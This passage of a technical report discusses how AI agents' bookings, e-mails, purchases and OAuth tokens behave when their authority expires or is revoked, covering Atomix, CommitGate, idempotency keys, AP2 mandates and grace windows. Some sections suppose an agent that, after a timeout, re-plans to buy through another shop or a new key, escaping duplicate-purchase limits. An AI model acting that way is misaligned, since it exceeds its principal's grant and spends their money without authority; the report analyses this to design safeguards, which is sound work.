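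Sealing covers only the agent's own work, but other agents may be changing the same records. For example, the agent might read the meeting time from the traveller's calendar and write "10:00" in the e-mail while another agent that started earlier is moving the meeting to 14:00. Atomix should wait for the other agent to finish.

To decide when it has waited long enough, Atomix gives each piece of work an *epoch*, a number that only goes up. Each resource *r*, such as the calendar, has a *frontier*. The orchestrator may raise the frontier to *e* only after every transaction on that resource with an epoch below *e* has committed or aborted. If *e*(*T*) is the highest epoch recorded in transaction *T*, and *R*(*T*) is the set of resources that *T* read or affected, *T* may commit only when

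frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every *r* in *R*(*T*).

If the trip has epoch 12 and the calendar change has epoch 9, the calendar's frontier cannot pass 9 until the change is finished, so the e-mail waits. Once the other agent has moved the meeting, the frontier can rise to 12. Atomix then finds that the calendar has a newer version than the one the agent read, so it aborts the trip and schedules another attempt without e-mailing the client the wrong time.

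Because each resource has its own frontier, work on unrelated trips doesn't have to wait. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with four simulated agents that tried to cancel or redirect the same shop order. Locking the order only during each call left 4.9 conflicting changes per run on average. Atomix left none in 100 runs. Holding a lock for the whole task also left none, but agents waited 112 milliseconds on average, and 45 milliseconds even when they worked on different orders.

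### The e-mail from call to release

The confirmation e-mail passes through the system as follows:

1. The agent calls the e-mail tool with the client's address and the text.
2. The adapter labels the call irreversible. Atomix stores it and returns an acknowledgement that the message is in the queue. The mail server receives nothing.
3. The agent finishes its other calls, and the orchestrator seals the transaction.
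4. Atomix applies the progress rule and looks for outdated reads. It then runs the *pre-commit hook*, an optional check that the developer supplies.
5. If everything passes, Atomix sends the e-mail, accepts the bookings as final and reports that the transaction has committed. Otherwise it discards the e-mail and cancels the bookings in reverse order of dependency.

In the half-booked trip, the car-hire firm's refusal at 15:00:02 would abort the transaction before the client was told to expect a visit. The airline and the hotel would be no better off than under a saga, because they see their bookings as soon as the agent makes them. Atomix would also face the same obstacle as a saga in cancelling those bookings, because the agent's grant ended at 15:00:00.

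A queued acknowledgement works for a message that needs no answer, but not for a negotiation, because, as Trofimov and Novikov point out, an agent can't learn how the other side will react to an offer without sending it. While the message to the client is still queued, the agent also shouldn't tell the traveller that the client knows about the visit.

### Tests with faulty tools and unwanted e-mails

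Mohammadi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on retail tasks from τ-bench and made tool calls fail at random. Some calls failed before doing anything, while others took effect but lost the reply. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no stray effects, duplicates or unresolved compensation. The table gives the clean success rates for Atomix and four of the seven alternatives:

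| Method | No faults (10 tasks) | 10% of calls fail (30 tasks) | 30% of calls fail (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Saga with compensation | 60% | 37% | 7% |
| Try, then confirm or cancel | 60% | 40% | 3% |
| No protection | 50% | 27% | 0% |

The other three also scored between 3% and 7% at the highest fault rate. A 30% fault rate is deliberately harsh. The samples are also small, which probably explains why Atomix seems to do better with some faults than with none.

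Checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state and reruns the steps, is statistically tied with Atomix. At the highest fault rate, it succeeded in 16 of 30 tasks and Atomix in 17. A larger comparison of 114 runs at the 10% rate also found no significant difference. Atomix's lead over the other methods depends on the pattern of faults. When faults came in bursts of three, Atomix succeeded in 20 of 30 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent with no protection.

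The e-mail test separates Atomix from checkpoint replay much more clearly. It included 500 cases in which a transaction failed and its e-mail should not go out, and another 500 in which the e-mail was valid. Five causes accounted for 100 failures each: a broken tool, a timeout, an outdated read, a veto by the pre-commit hook, and an agent trying several plans and rejecting the one that included the e-mail.

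| Method | Unwanted e-mails sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try, then confirm or cancel | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with the e-mail tool mislabelled | 300 |

Every method delivered all 500 valid e-mails, so Atomix didn't reach zero by blocking everything. Checkpoint replay failed after broken tools and timeouts because it repeated calls that had already sent a message.

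Two older techniques matched Atomix here, but only after the researchers wrote special code for the e-mail tool. "Try, then confirm or cancel" needed about 50 lines per tool and the locks needed 30, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter. The main argument for Atomix is therefore that each new tool takes less work. The researchers also implemented the competing methods themselves, so the results compare techniques rather than finished products.

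### What can still go wrong

Holding an effect back works only if the adapter labels it correctly. That label can be a single line of code, as the mislabelled e-mail tool shows, and developers can't copy it from a standard description of the tool. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The protocol offers four optional hints, such as whether a tool only reads data or may destroy it, but none indicates whether a runtime can hold a call back or compensate for it.

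As with a saga, a transaction with two irreversible effects remains risky. If Atomix has e-mailed the client but keeps failing to reach the client's driver, it can only stop and record which message went out. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no runtime can do better unless the services offer a prepare phase.

The prototype is also small, at about 2,000 lines of Python in a single process. An agent system spread over several machines would need a shared store for the frontiers and a replicated log of effects, neither of which exists yet. The protection fails if the orchestrator raises a frontier too early. In a test of that mistake, all 200 transactions committed out of order.

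### A wider set of guarantees

Atomix can check whether a transaction is complete and whether earlier work has finished, but not whether the agent has done the right thing. In one test, it committed all 22 deliberately invalid transactions without a pre-commit hook and none with a suitable hook.

Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, build that judgement into the transaction itself. They adapt the four classic database guarantees to agents:

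- *Atomicity*: effects become visible only after the required steps and checks succeed.
- *Consistency*: the result fits the task and the evidence, even if the agent takes a different route each time.
- *Isolation*: agents working at the same time do not corrupt one another's work, and failed attempts do not affect later ones.
- *Durability*: results, and the evidence for them, survive a crash.

The agent explores the data, writes code and then checks it. Part of the check uses a small language model to measure how much the evidence raises the probability the model assigns to the code. If the evidence makes little difference, the agent tries again.

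On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-analysis tasks, the agent scored 74.6%, against 64.0% for Anthropic's Claude Code with the same underlying model. With a stronger model the gap was only 3.2 points. Keeping failed attempts out of the agent's files and memory seems to help, since the score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3% without that separation.

These tasks involve files and calculations, with no outside party such as a hotel or client. The design is meant to roll back or compensate for "recoverable effects", which do not include the e-mail. The tests measured whether the agent's answers were right and did not involve withdrawing its permission partway through.

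### Ready, but no longer authorised

A transaction can meet every condition in Atomix even after the agent's authority has ended. The progress rule establishes that earlier work has finished, not whether the principal still permits the effect. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated this difference by combining Atomix with CommitGate, his program for checking authority at the commit point.

He used five conditions, each starting with a valid approval to publish something. One setup ran Atomix with checks on the resource only. The other added CommitGate and a check of authority inside the database transaction that made the change. Atomix can release effects by two routes, and he tried both, making 20 scripted runs in all. The route made no difference:

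| Condition | Resource checks only | With CommitGate and the database check |
|---|---|---|
| Approval still valid | 2 authorised publications | 2 authorised publications |
| Approval expired | 2 unauthorised publications | 2 refusals by CommitGate |
| Owner revoked it before CommitGate's check | 2 unauthorised publications | 2 refusals by CommitGate |
| Owner revoked it after CommitGate's check | 2 unauthorised publications | 2 refusals by the database |
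| One approval ended, another still valid | 2 authorised publications | 2 authorised publications |

The resource-only setup therefore published ten times, six of them without authority. Every one of those effects was ready for release by Atomix's rules, so Atomix had not malfunctioned. Twenty scripted runs can't be used to estimate how often this would happen in practice, but they are enough to prove that an effect can be ready for release without the authority to release it.

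Both setups had registered the approval among the things the transaction depended on, but Atomix's check for outdated reads can still miss a revocation. Atomix raises a record's version number only when one of its own transactions commits a change, so the number stays the same when an owner revokes an approval through another service or when the clock reaches 15:00:00.

A developer could check the grant in the pre-commit hook. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) proposes a broader set of checks at commit and also identifies the hook as the place to attach an application's own validation. Checking the grant there would catch an approval that had already ended but, like any separate check, would miss one that the owner revoked just afterwards. Santos-Grueiro's database closed that gap, but an ordinary mail server has no information about the traveller's grant, so for an e-mail the hook is the last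 practical check. The gap between the hook and sending should normally be short, but it grows if several messages are waiting, because Atomix runs the hook once and then sends them one by one.

### The cost of waiting

Atomix's own work takes a negligible 7.7 microseconds per step. The noticeable delay comes from waiting for the rest of the transaction, and the agent's grant may end during that wait. Surapani and colleagues call losing authority during a long task *authorisation decay*. Holding effects back leaves more time for it to happen.

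Suppose a grant lasts ten minutes and the agent is equally likely to write its e-mail at any moment in that time. If Atomix holds the e-mail for five seconds, the chance that the grant expires before the e-mail is sent is 5/600, or about 0.8%. The chance is 10% if Atomix holds it for one minute, and 50% for five minutes. The true figures are probably higher, because agents tend to write confirmations near the end of a job and the principal may revoke the grant early.

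Suppose the car-hire firm had accepted the booking at 15:00:02, two seconds after the grant expired. The trip would be complete and the e-mail ready to send. Atomix alone would send it without permission. If the hook checked the grant, the result could be worse for the traveller, because a veto aborts the whole transaction. Atomix would discard the e-mail and then try to cancel the flight, room and car that the traveller wanted. It would be better to put the e-mail in a second transaction that starts after the bookings have committed, so that a late refusal stops only the e-mail.

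Asking the traveller to approve the message again also takes time. *Cordon*, which holds outside effects in a similar queue, ties each approval to one action, one recipient and a period of time. In its tests, a mode that approved every request raised the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. A traveller on a plane could easily take three hours to respond.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) gives each held call a deadline, after which the call expires and an approval has no effect. An approval in time releases exactly the request that the approver saw, which the agent cannot rewrite in the meantime. The software released with the paper demonstrates holding a call, but not yet resuming one safely. A deadline still seems a sensible addition to Atomix, because it stops a message from going out long after anyone wanted it. The deadline should be no later than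 the end of the grant, unless the traveller has given the e-mail a longer grant of its own.

### The client who hears nothing

Holding back the e-mail protects the client from a promise that someone would later withdraw, but the client can't tell a delayed message from a discarded one. A client who is keeping the morning free until a confirmation arrives can't offer that time to anyone else while the e-mail is in the queue.

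The message may also never leave the queue. When the researchers stopped the frontier from advancing, all 200 transactions in the test waited without committing. A hung agent can cause the same delay until the orchestrator stops waiting for it. In separate crash tests, they stopped the program 50 times just before it logged an effect and 50 times between the log entry and the effect. All 100 effects were lost, but none were duplicated. Losing an e-mail is the safer failure if it should not go out, but it doesn't help someone waiting for a valid one. Cordon keeps unsent messages in its queue after a crash, which gives the client a better chance of an answer, but the system needs to check the grant again before sending it.

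Atomix reports failed and partial transactions to whoever runs the system, not to the client. A careful agent could reduce the client's risk by writing early to say that it is arranging a visit, that it will confirm by 18:00, and that the client should otherwise assume nobody is coming. The traveller would have to permit this second e-mail too. But nobody would need to withdraw it if the trip fell through, and the client would know when to stop waiting.

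## A purchase with no reply: retries and payment holds

A lost reply can leave an agent unsure whether its purchase went through. Suppose a principal lets an agent buy one camera, for up to $600, until 15:00:00. The agent sends the order at 14:59:58, and then the connection drops. At 15:00:05 the agent has still heard nothing. The shop may never have received the order, may have rejected it, or may already be packing the camera.

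When a reply is lost, programs usually send the request again, labelled so that the shop can recognise the repeat and not sell a second camera. But this agent no longer has permission to buy a camera.

### How an idempotency key works

The label is an *idempotency key*, an identifier sent with a request so that a repeat does not take effect twice. Many payment companies support such keys, and Jena, Dalal and Tishkin (2026), in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, propose a common standard for the web. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* and Stripe's *Advanced error handling* explain how one payment company handles them in version 1 of its interface, which covers most of its services:

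1. The sender creates a key, usually a long random string, and sends it with the request.
2. Stripe checks the request. If the sender's credential is invalid or a required detail is missing, Stripe refuses the request and stores nothing under the key.
3. Once Stripe has begun to carry out the request, it stores the answer it gives, whether that is a success or an error.
4. If the same key arrives again with the same details, Stripe returns the stored answer and does not charge the card again. If the details differ, it returns an error.
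5. If the original request is still running, Stripe refuses the repeat. The sender should wait and then try again with the same key.

The draft standard follows much the same pattern. It also lets a service compare requests by a *fingerprint*, which may cover the whole request or only selected fields. If a shop's fingerprint covers the item and the price but not the delivery address, an agent that repeats its order with a new address will get the old answer. It may then wrongly infer that the camera is going to the new address.

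Stripe tells senders to treat a server error as an unknown outcome, because the charge may have gone through anyway. Repeat requests return the same error for as long as Stripe stores it, even if Stripe has since completed the charge, so the sender has to look up the payment or wait for a separate notification. The payment is easier to recognise later if the sender included its own order number in the original request.

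Version 2 of Stripe's interface treats errors differently. Repeating a request changes nothing if the original succeeded, but if it failed or partly failed, Stripe carries out the failed work again, according to its *API v2 overview*. The payment may therefore not happen until the repeat, even though Stripe received the original request.

The draft standard has moved towards allowing this. Under an earlier version, *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena and Dalal, 2025), services were to answer a repeated request with the earlier result, "success or an error". Under the October 2026 version, the response should be consistent with the request having been completed as the user intended, though the wording is still under discussion. That suits a user who still wants the camera. But after a revocation, what the user intended when the agent sent the request is no longer a good guide.

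### How long a key lasts

A principal may take hours or days to renew a grant, and by then the shop may have deleted the idempotency key. *Idempotent requests*, from the billing company Chargebee, gives a window of only 30 minutes. Stripe keeps keys for version 1 of its API for at least 24 hours, and once it deletes a key, it treats a repeated request as new. Version 2 recognises repeats for 30 days.

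The table shows what could happen if the first order succeeded and the agent repeats it under a renewed grant, either two hours later or at 9:00 two days later:

| Service | Key lasts | Repeat after 2 hours | Repeat after 42 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chargebee | 30 minutes | May buy a second camera | May buy a second camera |
| Stripe, version 1 | At least 24 hours | Buys nothing more | May buy a second camera |
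| Stripe, version 2 | 30 days | Buys nothing more | Buys nothing more |

An agent with a new grant should therefore check the age of its key before using it. Stripe advises senders not to retry an unresolved version 1 request after 24 hours, whether with the old key or a new one. They should look up the outcome instead and, if they can't establish it, contact Stripe before repeating the operation. The draft standard requires services to publish any expiry policy they have, so an agent's developer can find out when a key expires.

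### A retry after the grant has ended

Whether the agent may send anything at 15:00:05 depends on what the request could cause:

| Request | Possible effect | Authority it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Status query, such as looking up the order | None | Permission to read the order |
| Repeat, when the shop can only return a stored result | None | Permission to read the result |
| Repeat, when the shop has no stored result or would redo failed work | The purchase happens for the first time | A current grant to buy |

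The two kinds of repeat are the same message. The shop's records, which the agent can't see, determine which kind it is. Unless the agent knows that the shop has stored a final result, it has to assume that a repeat could buy the camera.

The safer rule is to require a current grant for any repeat of the order that might execute. There is a reasonable argument for letting the agent repeat the order without one, because it sent the original in time, the principal wanted the camera at that moment, and the repeat adds nothing to the original order. But if the first message never arrived, the shop would be making its first sale after the authority to buy had ended. Perhaps the principal revoked the grant because they found they already had a camera.

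A status query avoids this problem. As with the refunds described earlier, the agent needs a separate permission to read its orders that lasts longer than its permission to buy. For the camera, an extra day would probably be enough.

Services could also offer a type of retry that returns the stored answer if there is one and otherwise does nothing. The draft standard has no such option, but it should be fairly easy to add, since a service already has to look up the key before acting.

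Without a separate permission, even a harmless repeat of the request may fail, because a service will normally refuse an expired credential before it looks up the stored answer. Jena and colleagues leave the handling of such refusals to each service's documentation. The agent must not take a refusal at 15:00:05 to mean that the shop refused the order at 14:59:58, because the shop may have accepted the order and refused only the repeat request.

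### Why the $600 stays reserved

Revoking the grant blocks a retry but doesn't establish whether the first attempt went through. Zhou and Zhang note that protection against duplicates doesn't establish this either. A shop may reliably refuse to sell a second camera without telling the agent whether it sold the first. Only an answer about the original order, or a record that confirms its outcome, can settle the question.

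Until then, the system should keep the money reserved. Suppose two agents share a budget of $1,000, and the system reserved $600 for the camera before the first agent ordered it. If the system releases the $600 after the timeout, the second agent can spend the full $1,000. If the camera order turns out to have succeeded, the principal will have spent $1,600. If the system keeps the reservation, the second agent can spend only $400, so the total can't exceed the budget.

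The reservation must also outlast the grant. If the system deletes the reservation when the grant ends, and the principal then issues a new grant for one camera, the new grant starts with a full allowance and the agent can buy a second camera. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping a record of the request, its unknown outcome and the authorisation under which the agent submitted it. Any new grant for the same purpose should start from that record.

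A reservation can block useful work indefinitely if the shop never answers, a problem Zhou and Zhang leave open. They suggest basing the recovery rules on what each service can do, since some can cancel a pending request, some can only prevent duplicates and some can report an outcome. If a shop can do none of these, the practical solution is for a person to phone it.

### An agent that changes its plan

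Idempotency keys suit ordinary programs, which repeat the same request in the same form. An agent may instead respond to a timeout by reconsidering the task. Zhou and Zhang point out that it might change the details, split the order or switch to another tool, and the new request will then no longer share the old identifier. For the camera, the results could be:

| What the agent does after the timeout | What the key achieves |
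|---|---|
| Repeats the same order with the same key | At most one camera, while the shop keeps the key |
| Keeps the key but chooses faster delivery | The shop refuses the repeat, if its comparison covers delivery |
| Builds the order again with a new key | Nothing; the agent may buy two cameras |
| Orders the camera body and lens separately | Nothing; the agent may buy two of each |
| Orders from another shop | Nothing; the other shop has no record of the first order |

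A more capable agent could well be worse in this respect, because it is better at finding another way to get the camera. Zhou and Zhang's survey does not measure how often agents do this, but an instruction to finish the task despite errors would probably encourage it.

Stripe suggests deriving the key from something stable, such as a shopping cart's ID. This helps if the agent sends the same cart twice, but not if it abandons the cart and starts another. A better safeguard is to have ordinary code outside the model assign one ID to the task "buy a camera" and block every further purchase for that task until someone resolves the first. A shop can't make this check for the principal because it doesn't see orders placed elsewhere.

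### Card holds and capture

When the shop does receive the order, it may charge the card in two steps. The first is *authorisation*, in which the shop asks the buyer's bank to approve $600 and the bank holds that amount so the buyer can't spend it elsewhere. No money moves until the second step, *capture*, when the shop asks for the money, typically when it sends the goods. If the shop can't supply the camera, it can cancel the hold and avoid a refund.

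The hold ends by itself if the shop doesn't capture the money in time. Card networks and payment processors set the time limit, which depends on the kind of sale and is usually measured in days. This makes a card hold a type of reservation. If the shop's system crashed after the bank's approval and lost the order, the buyer would eventually get the $600 of spending power back without anyone acting.

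The expiry of a payment hold is riskier for the shop. Suppose the hold lasts seven days and the camera is out of stock for nine. If the shop sends the camera on day nine and only then tries to capture the payment, the bank may refuse, and by then the buyer may have spent the money or closed the card. The shop would then have to pursue the buyer for the $600. It should get a new authorisation before shipping, so that it still has the camera if the authorisation fails.

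An ordinary capture does not depend on the agent's grant. The bank approved the amount for the shop, so the shop can collect the money days after 15:00:00 without asking the agent for anything. Revoking the grant at this point won't stop the capture, so a principal who has changed their mind has to ask the shop to cancel the order, preferably before it captures the payment.

### Try, confirm or cancel

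*Try-confirm-cancel* applies the same idea to purchases from several firms. At each firm, "try" sets the item aside until a deadline, "confirm" completes the purchase and "cancel" releases the item. If the firm receives neither a confirmation nor a cancellation by the deadline, it releases the item.

A hold that expires at a set time greatly reduces the problem of a lost reply. If the agent asks a shop to hold the camera until 15:30 and gets no reply, it doesn't need to do anything more. Whether or not the shop received the message, the agent will have bought nothing, and any hold will end at 15:30.

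A lost reply to "confirm" is much harder to handle. The shop may have sold the camera or may be about to release it, so the agent again can't tell whether repeating the request would make the purchase for the first time. This may partly explain why try-confirm-cancel did so badly in the Atomix tests when many calls failed.

A shop can capture a held card payment after the agent's grant ends, but with try-confirm-cancel the agent usually confirms the purchase itself, so its grant has to last until then. If an agent holds a camera at one shop and a matching lens at another, and its grant ends after it has confirmed only the camera, the lens goes back on sale and the principal gets only the camera. The agent should therefore start confirming only when it has enough time left to confirm everything.

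### When an AP2 mandate expires

Ordinary card systems receive no information about the agent's grant, but AP2 sends evidence of it with the purchase. The user signs constraints in advance as an *open mandate*, and the agent signs the particular purchase as a *closed mandate*. The agent presents both. The shop sees a mandate for the goods, and the payment firms see one for the payment.

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out the order in which the parties check these mandates. The table applies it to the camera, with open mandates that expire at 15:00:00:

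| Time | Step | Who checks a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| 14:59:50 | The agent asks for a payment token | Credential provider, such as a digital wallet |
| 14:59:58 | The agent sends the token and the order to the shop | Nobody yet |
| 14:59:59 | The shop accepts the order and starts the payment | The shop |
| 15:00:00 | The open mandates expire | Nobody |
| 15:00:01 | The payment request reaches the processor | The shop's payment processor |
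| Nine days later | The shop sends the camera and captures the payment | AP2 sets out no check |

Each party presumably compares the expiry time with its own clock. If so, the shop would accept the order and the processor would refuse the payment two seconds later. This does little harm if the shop waits for the processor's answer before confirming the sale. A shop that confirms first may have promised a camera to a buyer whose agent can no longer pay.

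An expiry time is optional. In the example in AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the open mandate lasts one hour, and the closed mandate that the agent signs 13 seconds later has no expiry time of its own. The user can also limit the dates on which the payment may take place, but the definition of that limit does not distinguish between authorising a card and capturing the payment. If a mandate names no date, the payment should happen immediately. It is unclear how these rules apply when a shop authorises the card today and captures the payment in nine days.

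If a party does refuse an expired mandate, the agent may not learn why. AP2's *Agent Authorization* defines four error codes, but none is specific to expiry or revocation. A mandate that fails verification produces "invalid_credential", which the agent must treat as final. The refusal may include a written explanation, but this is optional. A separate code for expiry would be useful, because an expired mandate should lead the agent to ask the user for a new one, whereas a forged mandate calls for an investigation.

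Revocation gets even less attention. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* recommends that shopping agents let users manage active mandates, limit how long mandates last and notify users of what is happening. However, AP2's core specification has no message for telling a shop or wallet that a user has withdrawn a mandate. The user can ask the agent to stop using it, but that offers little protection if the agent is the reason for withdrawing it.

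### A missing receipt under AP2

Under AP2, once an agent has presented an open mandate, it may not present another until it receives a signed rejection of the first. The rule is meant to stop the agent from approving several different purchases under one open mandate. If the camera shop's reply never arrives, the agent has no rejection, so it can't go to another shop. This prevents the re-planning problem but may leave the user without a camera. It is less clear whether the agent may resend the same order to the same shop.

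The payment processor has to send its signed receipt to both the agent and the credential provider (the wallet), so an agent that lost its copy could ask the wallet whether the payment went through. The agent would need permission to read the receipt, but not permission to buy. AP2 doesn't define such a query, but a wallet could easily offer one.

The rule works only if something makes the agent follow it. AP2 makes the shopping agent responsible for preventing double spending, but its *Security and Privacy Considerations* says that every agent must be treated as a potential attacker. Keeping the agent's signing key away from the language model reconciles the two. Ordinary code, or an outside company, can check each closed mandate and refuse to sign one that overlaps with an unsettled purchase. AP2 describes this as one possible design but does not require it. If the model can use the key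 freely, the rule holds only when the model follows it.

AP2's spending limits offer some further protection. When a user allows repeated purchases within a total budget, whoever checks the budget must add each amount to the running total on approval. The camera's $600 would then count against the budget even if the agent never received the reply. AP2 doesn't specify whether to restore the amount if the payment later fails, so a user might lose part of the budget without getting anything for it.

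These protections apply only at shops that use them. In the August 2026 version of UCP, a checkout standard designed to work with AP2, mandates are an optional extension that applies only when both the shop and the agent's platform support it.

### The second camera and the unpaid one

If the agent orders again from another shop and both orders succeed, the buyer has $1,200 on hold or spent. Returning one camera may recover $600, less any return costs, but the buyer can't use that money until the shop releases the hold or pays the refund.

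The buyer would probably struggle to blame either shop. Under AP2, each could produce a valid mandate and a receipt for its own sale, and neither could have known about the other's. AP2 provides this evidence for disputes but leaves the payment networks to decide who is liable. The buyer may have a better claim against whoever supplied the agent, because it signed twice.

The shop takes more risk when it sends the goods before it has secured the money. It may have a signed mandate for the camera, but a mandate shows only that the buyer authorised the payment. If the hold has lapsed and the bank declines a new one, the shop has a record of the sale but hasn't been paid. Capturing the payment before dispatch protects the shop but moves the risk to the buyer, who may then wait nine days for a camera they have already paid for.

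## An access token that expires during a long job: grace windows

An agent buying one camera needs its grant for a few minutes, but many jobs outlast the agent's initial credential. Suppose a wholesaler's agent restocks a warehouse through a purchasing platform. It places 1,200 orders, averaging $80 each, at about five a minute, so the job takes four hours. For each order, the platform asks a supplier to set the goods aside and then confirms the purchase.

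The agent starts at 13:00 with an access token that lasts one hour. An *authorisation server* issues the token under OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a program act for a user without knowing the user's password. The purchasing platform checks the token.

### Four requests at 14:00

When the token expires at 14:00:00, the agent has requests at several stages. Their fate depends on whether the platform checks the token only on arrival or again when an order takes effect:

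| Request | Checked on arrival only | Checked again at effect |
|---|---|---|
| A batch of 40 orders, accepted at 13:59:50 and half done | Finishes | Stops partway |
| An order sent at 13:59:59 and still in transit | Refused | Refused |
| An order accepted at 13:58 and queued until 14:03 | Goes through at 14:03 | Refused at 14:03 |
| The next order, not yet sent | Refused, unless the agent gets a new token | Refused, unless the agent gets a new token |

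A presigned URL for Amazon's storage service, S3, is a link that carries its own permission and expiry time. According to AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs*, S3 checks the expiry time when a request arrives, so a large download that begins just before the link expires continues afterwards. If the connection drops and the client restarts the download after the link expires, S3 treats the restart as a new request and rejects it.

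A request can arrive after the token expires even if the agent sent it beforehand. Senbox's bug report *Unexpected closing of channels on S3 VFS* (2019) describes a program that sent a request to S3 one second before expiry. The request arrived just too late, and S3 rejected it.

The queued order is the hardest to predict. The platform may have stored only its approval of the order, in which case it won't check the token at 14:03. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) notes that a token may also have been used to create another token or start a separate job, so ending the first token may not end everything that depends on it.

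### An error after 25 orders

Suppose the platform checks the token again during the batch of 40, stops after 25 orders and returns an invalid-token error. Programs usually handle this error as if the service had rejected the request before processing any of it, so they get a new token and resend the whole request. The agent would then place 65 orders instead of 40, and the wholesaler would pay $2,000 for 25 duplicates.

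An idempotency key for each order prevents this only if the agent repeats its requests exactly, and *Always-On Agents* warns that an agent restored to an earlier checkpoint tends not to. The platform can help by listing the orders it completed, or by refusing a batch at the start if the token would expire before the batch finished.

Some products stop work partway. According to SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation*, one of its connectors can react to revocation events from Microsoft, and long operations such as collecting account data then fail if an administrator disables the connector's identity while they are running. The program can collect an incomplete list again after an interrupted read, but if it is interrupted while placing orders, the orders it has already placed remain with the suppliers.

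### Renewal without a fresh decision

An agent usually keeps a long job going with a *refresh token*, a second credential that it exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user. The wholesaler's agent could renew its access token at 14:00, 15:00 and 16:00 and finish at 17:00.

Watson (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*, a draft for the Internet's standards body, stresses that a refresh token only provides access tokens within an existing authorisation and does not renew the user's authorisation itself. In his example, a user authorises an application for 10 days, and the server requires the application to exchange its refresh token at least every 7 days. A refresh token issued on day 2 lasts another 7 days, but one issued on day 7 lasts only 3, because the authorisation ends on day 10.

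The draft would have the server report how long the authorisation has left. An agent could use that figure to work out the latest time it can safely start each order, or to warn the user that a job will run out of time. If the server reports no figure, the authorisation may have no fixed end, and the agent can keep renewing its access until someone revokes it.

Open-ended token renewal can keep a job running long after anyone wants it. Suppose the wholesaler finds most of the missing goods on a mislabelled pallet at 14:30, but nobody thinks to stop the agent. At 15:00 the authorisation server, which has no information about the pallet, confirms that the authorisation still stands and issues a new token. By 17:00 the agent has placed 750 unwanted orders, worth $60,000, without any malfunction.

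Surapani and colleagues recommend judging authority by the task's lifetime, the time of the last policy check and the number of actions so far, as well as the token's lifetime. The wholesaler could renew the token only while the restocking task is recorded as open. Someone would still have to mark the task closed at 14:30, but warehouse staff are more likely to update a task list than to revoke an OAuth token.

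### Three kinds of grace

Renewal works only while the authorisation lasts. Suppose instead that the wholesaler authorised the agent for one hour, so it cannot renew at 14:00. A *grace window* would let some actions through for a limited time afterwards. Three different arrangements go by that name:

| Kind of grace | Who enforces it | What it permits at 14:05 | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
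| Accepting late requests | The service that checks the token | New orders | A thief goes on buying with an expired token |
| Letting accepted work finish | The service that carries out the work | Orders accepted before 14:00 | The agent submits an enormous batch at 13:59 |
| Closing actions only | A service that can tell closing actions from others | Saving progress, releasing goods, notifying suppliers | The agent releases goods the wholesaler needs, or puts private data in a notice |

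The simplest kind of grace window, accepting late requests, is also the hardest to justify. If the platform accepts every request for 15 minutes after a one-hour token expires, the token really lasts 75 minutes and its stated end time is wrong. Watson's draft prohibits services from accepting expired access tokens for any purpose.

The storage company Tigris describes a narrower version, a grace period for delayed clients in which a service allows a 15-minute window around the time on a signed request. A similar rule for the wholesaler would allow the order sent at 13:59:59 but refuse one written at 14:00:05. But the sender supplies the time, so anyone with the signing key could backdate an order.

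Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, offers a well-documented example of letting work finish. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* sets out what happens by default when someone deletes a *pod*, which is one or more programs that run together:

1. Kubernetes records a deadline 30 seconds away.
2. It runs a clean-up script, if the developer has supplied one, and then signals the programs to stop.
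3. Meanwhile, load balancers stop sending the pod regular traffic. The pod should finish with the connections it already has open.
4. At the deadline, Kubernetes kills anything still running. A clean-up script that needs longer gets one extension of 2 seconds.

This limits how long the program can run but not what it does. Kubernetes cuts off new incoming work, but a program with a valid token could still place orders elsewhere during the 30 seconds. If the component managing the shutdown restarts while waiting, the pod gets the full 30 seconds again, so a restart after 25 seconds allows almost a minute in total.

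A grace window limited to closing actions needs a service that can sort actions by their effect. *LeaseGuard* (2026) shows how this might work, using a broker placed between an agent and the system the agent controls. When another task is using a resource, the broker allows harmless actions and releases of the resource, limits actions that would slow the other task, and blocks destructive ones unless someone has specifically overridden the block. It refuses any operation it doesn't recognise. LeaseGuard deals with conflicts between tasks, not expired authority, but a purchasing platform could sort actions in much the same way after 14:00.

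Closing actions can still do damage. Saving a file might overwrite a good one, and releasing a reservation might give up the last pallet of something the wholesaler needs. The platform should therefore let the agent release only goods it reserved itself, and send only a fixed message to suppliers it has already dealt with.

The platform can offer this window without accepting an expired token. Watson suggests that a program might hold several refresh tokens with different permissions and lifetimes. The agent could have one that allows ordering until 14:00 and another that allows closing actions until 14:10. The second would be much like the undo-only grant for the half-booked trip.

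### How long a revocation takes

Revocation can create an unintended grace window, because a service may keep accepting a revoked token until notice of the revocation reaches it. In the standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013) require the authorisation server to invalidate a token immediately. They acknowledge that in practice the notice may reach some servers before others, and they set no maximum delay.

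How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on the type of token. For some tokens, the service checks with the authorisation server each time a program presents one, so a revocation takes effect at the next request. Other tokens are self-contained, so a service can check them without contacting the authorisation server. The authorisation server then has to notify each service of the revocation separately or wait for the token to expire.

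The standard also requires servers to support revocation for refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If the wholesaler revokes the agent's authority at 14:05 and the server cancels only the refresh token, an agent that renewed at 14:00 can keep ordering until 15:00. In those 55 minutes it could place 275 orders, worth $22,000 in total.

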